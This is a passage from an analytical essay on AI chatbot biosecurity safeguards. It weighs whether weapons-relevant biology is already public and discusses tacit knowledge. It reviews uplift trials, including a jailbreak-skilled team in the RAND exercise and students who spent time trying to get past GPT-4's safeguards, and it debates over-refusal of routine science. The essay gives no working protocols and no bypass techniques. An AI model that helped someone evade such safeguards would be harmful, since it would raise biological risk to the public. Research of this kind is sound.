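Investigators must also distinguish attackers from scientists. Anthropic could not do so in its five September cases and banned all the accounts as a precaution, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. The bans may have interrupted a weapons program or a pandemic-prevention project. In one case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning dual-use work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic says its classifiers kept the researcher off its more capable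 models and that the weaker ones gave only limited uplift.

The argument would fail if follow-up investigations showed that nearly all flagged users were legitimate scientists and that people who had planned attacks were never flagged. It would also fail in practice if bans had no lasting effect. The chikungunya operator, for example, returned under new identities, though by then Anthropic had learned enough to disrupt the network and share what it found.

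### Narrow safeguards that nobody relies on alone

Several biosecurity specialists accept that chatbot safeguards can help but think most of the useful work is elsewhere. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "the vast majority" of measures to reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agreed and said closing basic gaps in biosecurity would give "the most bang for our buck". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) praised OpenAI's safeguards in *Risky Business* but said the real test would be how they perform.

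The developers say much the same about relying on safeguards alone. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, *Advanced AI Framework*, asks governments to impose duties on AI developers and to invest in making a biological attack harder to carry out. In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI proposes giving trusted public-interest institutions advanced AI for defense and preparedness. A company that believes its safeguards are only a partial barrier ought to want other barriers, though a cynic could see these proposals as handing the problem to someone else.

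The middle view also holds that safeguards should be narrow. Wintermute and colleagues, who measured refusals of routine science, lean this way, and so did Anthropic when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The company aimed the new protections at extended help with weapons projects, beyond what people could already do without a language model, and did not try to block single, commonly available facts, such as the chemical formula for sarin, a nerve agent. This concedes part of the public-information objection, since hiding a fact that anyone can look up does little good. Anthropic then broadened its safeguards when it launched Fable 5, and its August 2026 retuning only partly reversed that change.

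Developers can also exempt some users from a safeguard. According to Anthropic's risk report, up to 10,000 users at one large life sciences company could be exempt from the classifier restrictions, as were a few hundred other people. Customers with US security clearances could use a separate government version. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organizations only to individual employees who need them. Exemptions let a developer keep strict rules for the public without stopping all professional work, but a vetted employee could still be the disgruntled virologist many experts fear.

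People who share the middle view disagree about how narrow the safeguards should be. Some people who have written biosecurity proposals would rather restrict ordinary accounts too much, because they expect few users to need specialized virology, and give verified researchers more access. Manheim would go further and leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of a model's training text. He admits this would make the model less useful for some research, but he suspects the trade-off is worth it because the model would be "very hard to misuse". Vaccine developers who already complain about refusals would find such a model much worse than a badly tuned filter, because no exemption could give them access to knowledge the model never had.

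## Is weapons-relevant biological knowledge already public?

The claim that the information is public, which critics of the safeguards and AI companies have both made, can mean any of four things:

1. The information exists somewhere in print.
2. Someone without training could find it.
3. That person could tell a correct version from a wrong one.
4. That person could act on it and make it work.

There is strong evidence that most weapons-relevant biological knowledge is already in print. In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of a bioweapon because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of the evidence, quotes the commission and agrees with it. In a 2023 explainer, summarized in Homeland Security News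 Wire's *Does AI Enable and Enhance Biorisks?*, Steph Batalis of Georgetown wrote that even non-experts could cause biological harm without AI, because they did not need it to find the foundational information. But governments keep parts of their old weapons programs secret, and a capable model may combine published facts into a conclusion that nobody has published.

Skeptics such as Lentzos and colleagues agreed with OpenAI that the information was public but that many people would struggle to find it. Beginners, for example, often don't know which search terms to use. Lentzos and colleagues said only that people with above-average search skills could find the information. They also quote OpenAI's 2023 safety document for GPT-4, in which the company named as a key risk the model's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and so shorten the time users spend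 on research.

Judging the information is harder still. The journalist who wrote Transformer's article on biorisk, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in a free public database. The entry was easy to find but almost meaningless to a reader outside that specialty. Chatbots do not reliably solve this problem, because they make mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols contained critical errors that a non-expert could not have spotted. So the public record is a poor guide for a novice, and how much better a chatbot is depends on how often it is right.

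The last claim, that an untrained reader could act on the information, is the weakest, and most specialists in weapons history reject it. This is awkward for the skeptics, because the strongest argument that chatbots are harmless is that reading does not make anyone capable, not that everyone already has the information.

### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Long before chatbots existed, scientists and governments argued about information that was already partly public. In 2011 two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. The laboratories submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and in December the National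 Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to pause such work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year.

Part of the dispute was about whether the information was still secret enough to protect. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and other scientists had seen the manuscripts. Kawaoka argued in *Nature* that enough was already in print for people to make a transmissible virus of this kind, so removing details from his paper would mainly hinder legitimate researchers. The panel's members thought the possible harm was great enough to justify withholding the methods anyway.

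The panel reversed its advice in March 2012, after both laboratories had revised their papers. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. Its members judged that the revised papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the genetic changes could help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in birds. Nobody had a workable way to share the full details only with the researchers who needed them, either. The Dutch government required an export license for Fouchier's manuscript, which it then granted. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June. *The AI bioweapon risk isn't jailbreaks* (Sørensen, 2026) describes a similar argument that broke out after a Canadian team published its reconstruction of the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, in 2018.

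Critics of chatbot safeguards can fairly cite the bird-flu case, in which a panel of experts tried to restrict dangerous biology and gave up within months. But the panel was deciding whether to publish two papers, which can't be undone. A chatbot's refusal leaves published papers available and withholds only its help with them, and the developer can change the rule the next day. Trusted access also provides a rough version of what the panel lacked, a way to share restricted details only with vetted researchers.

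### Why a written protocol is not enough

The idea of tacit knowledge in science goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that scientists rely on know-how passed on through practice and tradition as well as on explicit methods. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, applied it to weapons after collecting an oral history of the American and Soviet programs. In Hear This Idea's interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says people believe biological weapons are easy to make because analysts borrowed the habit, from nuclear policy, of asking who can get the materials and technology. Almost anyone can buy biological technology because it has so many peaceful uses, so, she argues, analysts wrongly conclude that the weapons must be easy to make too.

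Her best evidence comes from Soviet factories. Scientists at a Russian institute designed anthrax and smallpox weapons and sent extensive protocols and samples to the plants that would produce them. The plants could not make the weapons from the documents. The plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took five years to produce anthrax. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and adapting the protocol to the plant's equipment, people and local conditions took another three years of testing. Even then, the weapon differed from the original. The staff were professionals with state funding and complete written instructions, far more than a chatbot could give a novice.

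Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the failure by distinguishing several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to one person, who may not be aware of it and can pass it on only by working next to someone for a long time. Some belongs to a team and is lost when the team breaks up. Some lies in how an organization divides its work and learns from mistakes. Secrecy especially damages this last kind, because people who are hiding cannot freely share what they learn.

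Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and security, reached similar conclusions from interviews with weapons scientists and civilian researchers. She examined a 2002 experiment in which American scientists made poliovirus from its published genetic sequence, which many commentators took as proof that terrorists could soon do the same. Vogel found that the work depended on a preparation that often failed for no obvious reason, even when experienced researchers made it, and that the laboratory relied on people who had learned to make it through hands-on practice. Little of this was apparent from the paper that reported the experiment.

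The most famous terrorist case supports the same conclusion. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had spent years trying to make biological weapons. It had money, laboratories and members with science degrees. According to Sørensen, who draws on a reconstruction led by the former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, the cult attempted at least six biological attacks between 1990 and 1995, and every one failed. It made mistakes in choosing strains, processing them and dispersing them, and repeatedly interrupted its own program because it feared a police raid. Islamic State later had hundreds of people and more than $10 million a year for chemical and biological weapons. It carried out dozens of chemical attacks but never deployed a biological weapon.

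Lack of knowledge may have contributed to Aum's failure, although the case is often cited as proof that information was not the obstacle. Skill and organization explain much of the failure, but some of Aum's errors were bad decisions that a knowledgeable adviser, including a chatbot that gave good advice, might have caught. Batalis told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, which makes it hard to say whether a lack of knowledge or something else stops people.

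The Soviet evidence is also limited because the factories were trying to mass-produce a military weapon, and a smaller attack takes less skill. Lentzos and colleagues place biological weapons on a spectrum and mention a cult that poisoned salad bars with salmonella, a crude attack that didn't require a team of weapons scientists. The skill barrier is therefore highest for the most harmful attacks, but nobody knows exactly how much lower it is for simpler ones.

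### The objection that the barrier is overstated

The most direct challenge to this literature comes from Brent and McKelvey (2025), who argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, published by RAND, that AI companies' safety assessments wrongly rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier to misuse. They treat knowledge as tacit only while nobody can easily put it into words, as the commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) explains. They break the supposed barrier down into separate abilities, such as choosing between alternatives and working out why something went wrong, and claim that a language model can describe each of them.

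Brent and McKelvey offer two main pieces of evidence. The first is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian extremist who bombed central Oslo in 2011. He had no real scientific training, but he taught himself from the internet and built a bomb through a long series of difficult steps, solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey say this work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. The second is a set of conversations with three 2024 models, made by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report that all three gave accurate guidance on recovering live poliovirus, the virus Vogel had used to show how much the written record leaves out.

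An obvious objection to the Breivik comparison is that he was doing chemistry. Aum also succeeded at chemistry but failed at biology, with the same money and many of the same people. Biology is harder partly because it is more complex, but also because living material is so sensitive to handling that a careful amateur can follow every step and still fail. Studying the one amateur who succeeded is also unrepresentative, but this matters less here than it would in most fields, because Brent and McKelvey want to show that the barrier is unreliable, and one success would be enough with a weapon that could start a pandemic.

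The conversations show that models can produce correct text. That bears on whether a novice could find and judge the information, but it does not show that the novice could carry out the work. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects more broadly that analysts avoid this problem by defining tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that anyone could write down. Such tips exist, but they leave out unconscious personal skill and the knowledge held by a team or an organization. In her view, even error-free instructions are only more text. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge*, for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, makes the same case from ordinary laboratory training, where students pick up muscle memory and sense memory from mentors.

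Scientists at SecureBio disagree. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and several colleagues write that the simplest path to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on inexperience as a defense. Their roughly 60 years of combined laboratory experience makes them good judges of how hard the techniques are, though experts may have forgotten how hard they were to learn. According to Revill and Jefferson (2023), older advances in information and communications technology had already partly eroded the tacit knowledge barrier. Participants in the trial of 153 novices often named YouTube as their most helpful resource, according to Transformer. Chatbot filters don't block videos, which can show hand movements that a paper can't describe.

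*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a new analysis of that trial by Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and their colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, gives the best evidence so far on how much of novices' failure comes from a lack of skill. It re-examines one task in which participants had to choose the right materials on paper before doing the laboratory work. In the group with chatbots, 60 people requested materials, and the original study recorded 56 of them as choosing correctly. Only 12 finished the task, so most seemed to have failed during the laboratory work.

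The laboratory notebooks showed that many participants had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used the right materials and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate at the practical step was as high as 41 percent, compared with the 21 percent that the original coding implied. Much of what had looked like missing skill was a planning error, and chatbots had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

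The 41 percent is probably an overestimate, since the people who chose the right materials may also have been more careful in the lab, and it comes from one task in a supervised study. It is still a reason not to treat every laboratory failure as proof that text can't help. It doesn't refute Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, whose argument concerns the whole development of a weapon and the organization behind it.

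### What the skill barrier means for refusals

Both sides of the safeguards debate use tacit knowledge, and it supports neither of them without a further assumption. Let $q$ be the chance that an attacker obtains correct and usable information, and let $s$ be the chance that the attacker can carry it out. The chance of success is then $q \times s$. If $q_0$ and $s_0$ are the chances with the best alternative, and $q_1$ and $s_1$ the chances with an unrestricted model, the uplift is

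$$p_1 - p_0 = (q_1 - q_0)\,s_0 + q_1\,(s_1 - s_0).$$

The term $(q_1 - q_0)\,s_0$ is the value of better information to someone whose skill stays the same, and $q_1\,(s_1 - s_0)$ is the value of coaching, meaning any help that makes the person better at the work.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot raises a novice's chance of getting good information from 20 to 80 percent, but only 1 novice in 1,000 could act on it successfully. The uplift is then 6 in 10,000. If the chatbot's coaching also raised the chance of acting on it successfully to 5 in 1,000, the uplift would be 38 in 10,000, mostly from coaching. So if skill can't be taught through text, refusals should achieve little against novices, because there is little uplift to remove. If models can coach, safeguards that interrupt coaching should matter more than safeguards that hide facts.

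Critics can't fully rely on both the argument that the knowledge is already public and the argument that skill is the real barrier. If the written record were all anyone needed, lack of skill wouldn't stop anyone. If skill is the real barrier, whether a chatbot can teach it matters much more than whether the text is in print, and we can't tell that from the text being public.

A trained actor already has the skill, so $s_0$ is high and any gain in information matters more. Denmark's Centre for Biosecurity and Biopreparedness distinguishes trained actors from novices in its June 2026 assessment of biological threats, the first update since 2020, which Sørensen summarizes in her essay. The center sees only a limited advantage for people without a professional background, because chatbots invent things and someone who already knows the answer has to check them. It sees a significant advantage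 for competent actors, above all in developing new weapons, where AI in specialized research tools can help predict the effect of a genetic change. The center estimates that up to 30,000 people worldwide hold virology doctorates that qualify them for advanced work with viruses. Its view of novices rests partly on studies from 2023 and 2024, which Sørensen notes are old by the standards of AI.

Lentzos was skeptical about chatbots in 2024. According to enikos.gr's *MI5*, a Greek report on an analysis in the *Guardian*, she now considers the use of AI by states and organizations that already have scientists and laboratories the most serious current concern, because AI strengthens their expertise. That is consistent with her earlier view that novices lack the skill, but it undermines the claim that everything useful is already public, because experts gain help with problems that nobody has solved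 in print.

Refusals are badly suited to this case because a competent scientist can get help by asking ordinary questions. Sørensen therefore thinks a strict rule applied to each question separately cannot work, and compares the current guardrails to airport screening.

### What is not public yet

Some of the most dangerous biological knowledge is not public because nobody has it yet. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found that existing AI tools could design relatively simple structures such as toxins but not a new virus, partly because nobody had collected the data to train a tool that could. It recommended that the government watch for such data. The finding on viruses was soon out of date, because in September 2025 researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used AI to design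 complete viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of them worked. Those viruses cannot infect people, and the developers had left viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms out of the model's initial training data.

In 2026, researchers at Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University proposed restricting some biological data before it spreads. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* describes their framework, which more than 100 scientists have endorsed. It would leave most biological data open and protect a narrow band that materially raises the potential for misuse. The main example is data that links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Legitimate researchers would still have access, much as they do to sensitive health records, but nobody could download the data anonymously. Governments would review the restrictions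 regularly as the science changed.

The proposal makes sense only if critics are wrong that all the relevant data is already public. Its supporters accept much of the critics' argument, since they agree that nobody can recall data once it is on the open web. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, one of the framework's writers, told Axios that she is worried about models trained on genetic sequences, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Developers of the sequence models currently have to guess which data to leave out. If the excluded data is still online, someone else can train the finished model on it. A chatbot's refusals do not prevent this, although Transformer reports that some researchers expect chatbots to operate such specialized tools for their users within a few years.

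Denmark already regulates some knowledge directly. According to Sørensen, its biosecurity law requires researchers who develop certain dual-use techniques to ask the authorities whether they need a license, so the law covers skills as well as dangerous samples. Such a rule applies to scientists before they publish, when a method can still be withheld.

Withholding information may become harder if AI systems can reconstruct what a developer holds back. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test, built by the UK's AI Security Institute, of whether AI coding agents can recreate a specialized biology tool from the limited information its developer has released. The institute expects agents to get better at this. If they do, keeping a tool private after publishing a paper about it would protect very little, unless the tool also depended on data that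 nobody else had.

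## What a chatbot adds to an internet search: the experiments

Researchers can measure uplift directly by giving two groups the same task and internet access, letting only one group also use a chatbot, and comparing the results. Several teams have done this since 2023 with tasks related to biological weapons. Some found no detectable benefit and others found a large one, partly because writing a plan, answering a hard question and growing cells in a dish are very different tests.

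The results also depend on whether the chatbot could refuse. A trial with the safeguards off estimates $p_1 - p_0$, the whole uplift, while a trial with them on estimates $p_g - p_0$, the uplift that gets past them. Critics can argue that the safeguards are unnecessary if $p_1 - p_0$ is close to zero, or ineffective if $p_g - p_0$ is large. Nobody can run a trial on real attacks, so every number below measures success at a stand-in task.

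### Two studies of 2023 chatbots

RAND, an American research institute, published the first controlled comparison, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), in January 2024. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers in four fictional scenarios, one of which involved a doomsday cult. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two others each also had one of two unnamed chatbots. The teams had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write an attack plan. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. The viability score was the geometric mean of the two, so a plan that scored high on one and very low on the other received a low viability score.

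The internet-only teams averaged 3.52 and the teams with chatbots averaged 3.30, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). None of the plans was good enough to carry out. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond what those chatbots could help with.

An experiment with twelve teams can detect only a very large effect. The published t-value implies a standard error of about 0.45 points, so the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Scores for the internet-only teams alone ranged from 2.99 to 4.32 depending on the scenario, and Mouton and colleagues say that differences between teams probably mattered much more than access to a chatbot. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quotes their public conclusion that language models "do not increase the risk" of a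 biological attack by a non-state actor, which is a stronger claim than the data support. RAND later published the opposite judgment by Brent and McKelvey, who relied on examples and had no control group.

Both chatbots had their safeguards on. One refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to Google. The other was more forthcoming, but its teams scored lower (2.96 against 3.64), perhaps because they trusted wrong answers or lost time checking them. The refusals may therefore have hidden some uplift from the first chatbot, but the second chatbot's answers seem to have helped little in 2023.

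An extra team skilled at jailbreaking got the highest score in the exercise, 5.24. Only four experts scored its plan, outside the formal review, which had lowered the other teams' scores by more than half a point on average. Judging from the chat logs, the team's biology score seemed to come from careful reading of published papers, not from the chatbot. This is good evidence for the critics' premise about public information, although it comes from one team. Two other extra teams, whose members knew little about biology or chatbots, also had chatbots and finished last and third from last.

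OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a larger study at the end of the same month. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as the internet. Everyone answered five written questions about the stages of making a biological threat, and graders scored the answers from 1 to 10 without knowing who had used GPT-4.

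GPT-4 raised the accuracy score by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 points for the students. Neither increase was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though the company says the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without that correction. GPT-4 saved no time, and OpenAI called the result "at most a mild uplift". The company also cautioned against relying on significance tests here, because they guard mainly against false alarms, and missing a real danger is the more serious error for a warning system.

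The experts used a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students used the ordinary version and spent what OpenAI calls a "non-trivial amount of time" trying to get around its safeguards. A rough text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and 1 percent of the experts'. The experts may have gained more because they asked better questions or because their model always answered, and the study cannot separate these explanations. Sessions lasted at most five hours, and GPT-4 could not browse the web.

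OpenAI's researchers were surprised by how easily participants found detailed protocols for dangerous pathogens online. They concluded that a lack of laboratory access and relevant expertise was more likely to hold people back than a lack of information, which is close to the skeptics' position.

### Anthropic's planning trials

By 2025 the models were much better, and Anthropic tested its own with the safeguards off. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the test in *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

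Anthropic says people using Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and made substantially fewer critical errors. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, described Opus 4's performance as "significantly greater" than that of Google search and earlier models, according to TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. The trials contributed to the company's decision to launch Opus 4 with stricter protections.

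Both groups could search the same public internet, so if the graders were right, Claude added something that participants could not easily get from public sources in two days. That is evidence against the claim that safeguards have nothing to protect because the information is already public. But the groups were tiny, the company was testing its own product, and a good written plan is far from a working weapon. Anthropic presents the result as an update to RAND's null finding and stresses how much models improved between late 2023 and mid-2025. Some of the difference could also come from the safeguards, which were on in RAND's exercise and off in Anthropic's. The Future of Life Institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined in July 2025.

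### Novices with hard questions and several chatbots

The largest uplift comes from a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. For *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English and psychology, worked through written questions for two months, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with chatbots. The other 47 had science backgrounds and could program, and each usually did one long computing task, either with the internet alone or with chatbots as well. The questions came from eight sets, and time limits ranged from 90 minutes to 13 hours per task. Participants with chatbots could use several side by side, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5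 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues report that chatbots made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio, meaning the odds of a right answer with chatbots divided by the odds without them. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, or between three and four times as high. This is still a large effect, and people with chatbots did better on seven of the eight sets.

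On the remaining set, a long virology task, the internet-only group scored 58 percent and the chatbot group 53 percent, not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues had given every participant the published paper the task depended on. They suspect this removed the chatbots' advantage, because nobody had to find the right paper. If so, part of the uplift on other tasks came from help with finding and selecting public information, the kind of help OpenAI worried about with GPT-4. The explanation is tentative, because the researchers accidentally left a required section out of the instructions for this task.

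Novices with chatbots also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. But the novices had up to 90 minutes per question and the experts had 15 to 30, so the comparison does not show that novices with chatbots would match experts given the same time.

The most relevant finding is that 89.6 percent of participants with chatbots gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current protections "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use, but their measure is weak. After each task, participants wrote comments on how it had gone, and an AI system checked the comments for signs of such difficulty. The researchers' suggested prompts covered frustrations with the chatbot but did not mention safeguards. The 89.6 percent therefore includes anyone who never met a refusal, or who met one but did not write about it. The automated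 coding was also noisy. It detected chatbot refusals in the comments of 25 percent of participants with chatbots and 22 percent of those with only the internet, who had no chatbot to refuse them.

The safeguards sometimes worked. When the researchers gave the long virology task to four models without a human user, two refused most or all of it. Several of the other sets contain ordinary biology questions that a sensible filter should let through. The study is good evidence that novices got substantial help from models with their safeguards on, which supports the theater charge in a way that a null result could not. It does not show how much more help they would have got with the safeguards off, so the safeguards could have blocked a lot of help or none.

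### What the Virology Capabilities Test measures

One of the eight sets was the Virology Capabilities Test, the SecureBio troubleshooting test on which o3 beat most expert virologists. Each question comes with a list of statements, and the test-taker must pick exactly the correct ones. A random guess gets a list of $k$ statements right with probability $1/2^k$, or about 6 percent for a list of four and 0.1 percent for a list of ten. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study averaged 5.1 percent with the internet alone and 27.7 percent with chatbots. The experts averaged 22.2 percent, so a model can beat most virologists and still get many questions wrong.

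Uplift is the difference between how well a person does with the model and how well a similar person does with a search engine. A model's own score on the test doesn't measure this, because it compares the model with an expert. Users don't automatically get a model's full ability. On a related set of molecular biology questions, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, but novices with chatbots scored 25.3 percent. A chatbot can also help someone who knows nothing a great deal and an expert who already knows the answer very little, and the model's score alone doesn't measure either effect.

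The test also leaves out part of the user's work. Experts have already noticed what went wrong and described it in the right vocabulary, whereas a novice in a real laboratory has to see that the cells look unhealthy and know which details to mention. The test is still useful for tracking whether $p_1$ might be rising. Anthropic says Claude went from below the expert average to comfortably above it within a year. Ho and Berg found in mid-2025 that models were close to a perfect score on most published multiple-choice tests of biological risk but not on this one, so it can still register improvement.

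### The laboratory trial

A written test cannot show whether a person could do the laboratory work. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, uses the term "real uplift" only for cases in which an AI system makes an untrained person competent at a complex technical task. Anthropic ran its own pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic procedures. It found no uplift, but even the participants who had only the internet did surprisingly well.

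The trial of 153 novices mentioned earlier was much larger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited people around Boston with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most were undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was one researchers use to carry genes into cells. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones.

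Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet alone. The chatbots ran without safety classifiers. The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop the models tested, helped fund the study and had a seat on its advisory board, but the researchers say that funders had no authority over the design.

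The main outcome was whether participants completed all three central tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with chatbots did (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 percent), so there was no sign on this measure that chatbots helped.

But so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the chatbot group to finish. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would have had about a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect if the chatbot had doubled the odds of success.

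After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to pool all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a chatbot makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes no effect and even a lower chance of success, but the estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5 percent. They also estimated that a chatbot makes completing the whole central sequence 1.32 times as likely. That would raise the internet group's rate of 6.6 percent to about 8.7 percent, a gain of about two people in every hundred.

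Other results favored the chatbots more clearly. On the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates was not quite statistically significant in the full sample (p = 0.059) but was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the chatbot group than of the internet group got that far.

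This is the best evidence for the theater charge's claim that classifiers had little help to block. With the classifiers off, novices who used leading models of mid-2025 were not noticeably more likely to complete the sequence than novices without them. The result covers only novices and those models. The researchers had also stocked the laboratory and split the work into separate tasks, so nobody had to obtain materials or run a whole project. They warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

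### Why the written tests and the laboratory disagree

Zhang's and Hong's studies both used novices and models from the same year, and their results differ less than the headlines suggest. Zhang's study found a large effect, with an odds ratio of 4.16 across its written tasks. Hong's laboratory trial found almost no effect, but its odds ratio for cell culture was about 1.8, and it had too few successes to measure a modest effect on the full sequence.

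Part of the remaining gap comes from chatbot answers that look right but are wrong. When laboratory participants had to assemble DNA, the chatbots often gave them incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with chatbots submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert would have caught many of these errors. Rodriguez and colleagues' reanalysis of the trial's notebooks supports this explanation.

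Users also have to know how to ask a chatbot for help. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for the chatbot to examine, and heavier users did no better at cell culture. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots, which may not be enough. Zhang's novices also often did worse than the models alone, so poor use of chatbots is probably a general problem. Someone planning an attack over many months might learn to use them better than a paid volunteer does in one summer.

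Some of the work depends on seeing and handling things, which may be why both groups in the laboratory preferred YouTube to any single chatbot. Over the eight weeks, the chatbot group became less convinced that chatbots had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that chatbots would have. The researchers had expected the cell culture task to be hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but it was much easier than assembling DNA, which depended heavily on information that the chatbots got wrong. Better models could correct those errors even if people's manual skills did not improve.

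The null result from Hong and colleagues is also weak evidence about what a novice could do with a 2026 model, because the trial used older ones. GPT-5 reached the participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues note that specialized biology tools released since then make significantly fewer errors in analyzing DNA sequences and writing protocols.

### Measuring uplift with the safeguards on

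A trial can show whether safeguards protect anyone only if it measures uplift both with and without them. The share of uplift that the safeguards remove is

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_g}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

If $R$ is 0, the safeguards do nothing, which is security theater in Schneier's 2009 sense. If $R$ is 1, a person with the guarded chatbot does no better than a person with a search engine. When $p_1$ is close to $p_0$, $R$ means very little, because there is almost no uplift to remove.

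Calculating $R$ requires three groups of similar people doing the same tasks: one with the internet, one with a guarded chatbot and one with an unguarded chatbot. None of these studies had all three groups.

| Study | Participants | Safeguards | Result with a chatbot, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | On | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9 |
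| OpenAI, experts | 50 | Off | 0.88 points higher out of 10 |
| OpenAI, students | 50 | On | 0.25 points higher out of 10 |
| Anthropic | Groups of 8 to 10 | Off | Much higher plan scores |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | On | Over 17% correct against about 5% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Classifiers off | 5.2% against 6.6% finished |

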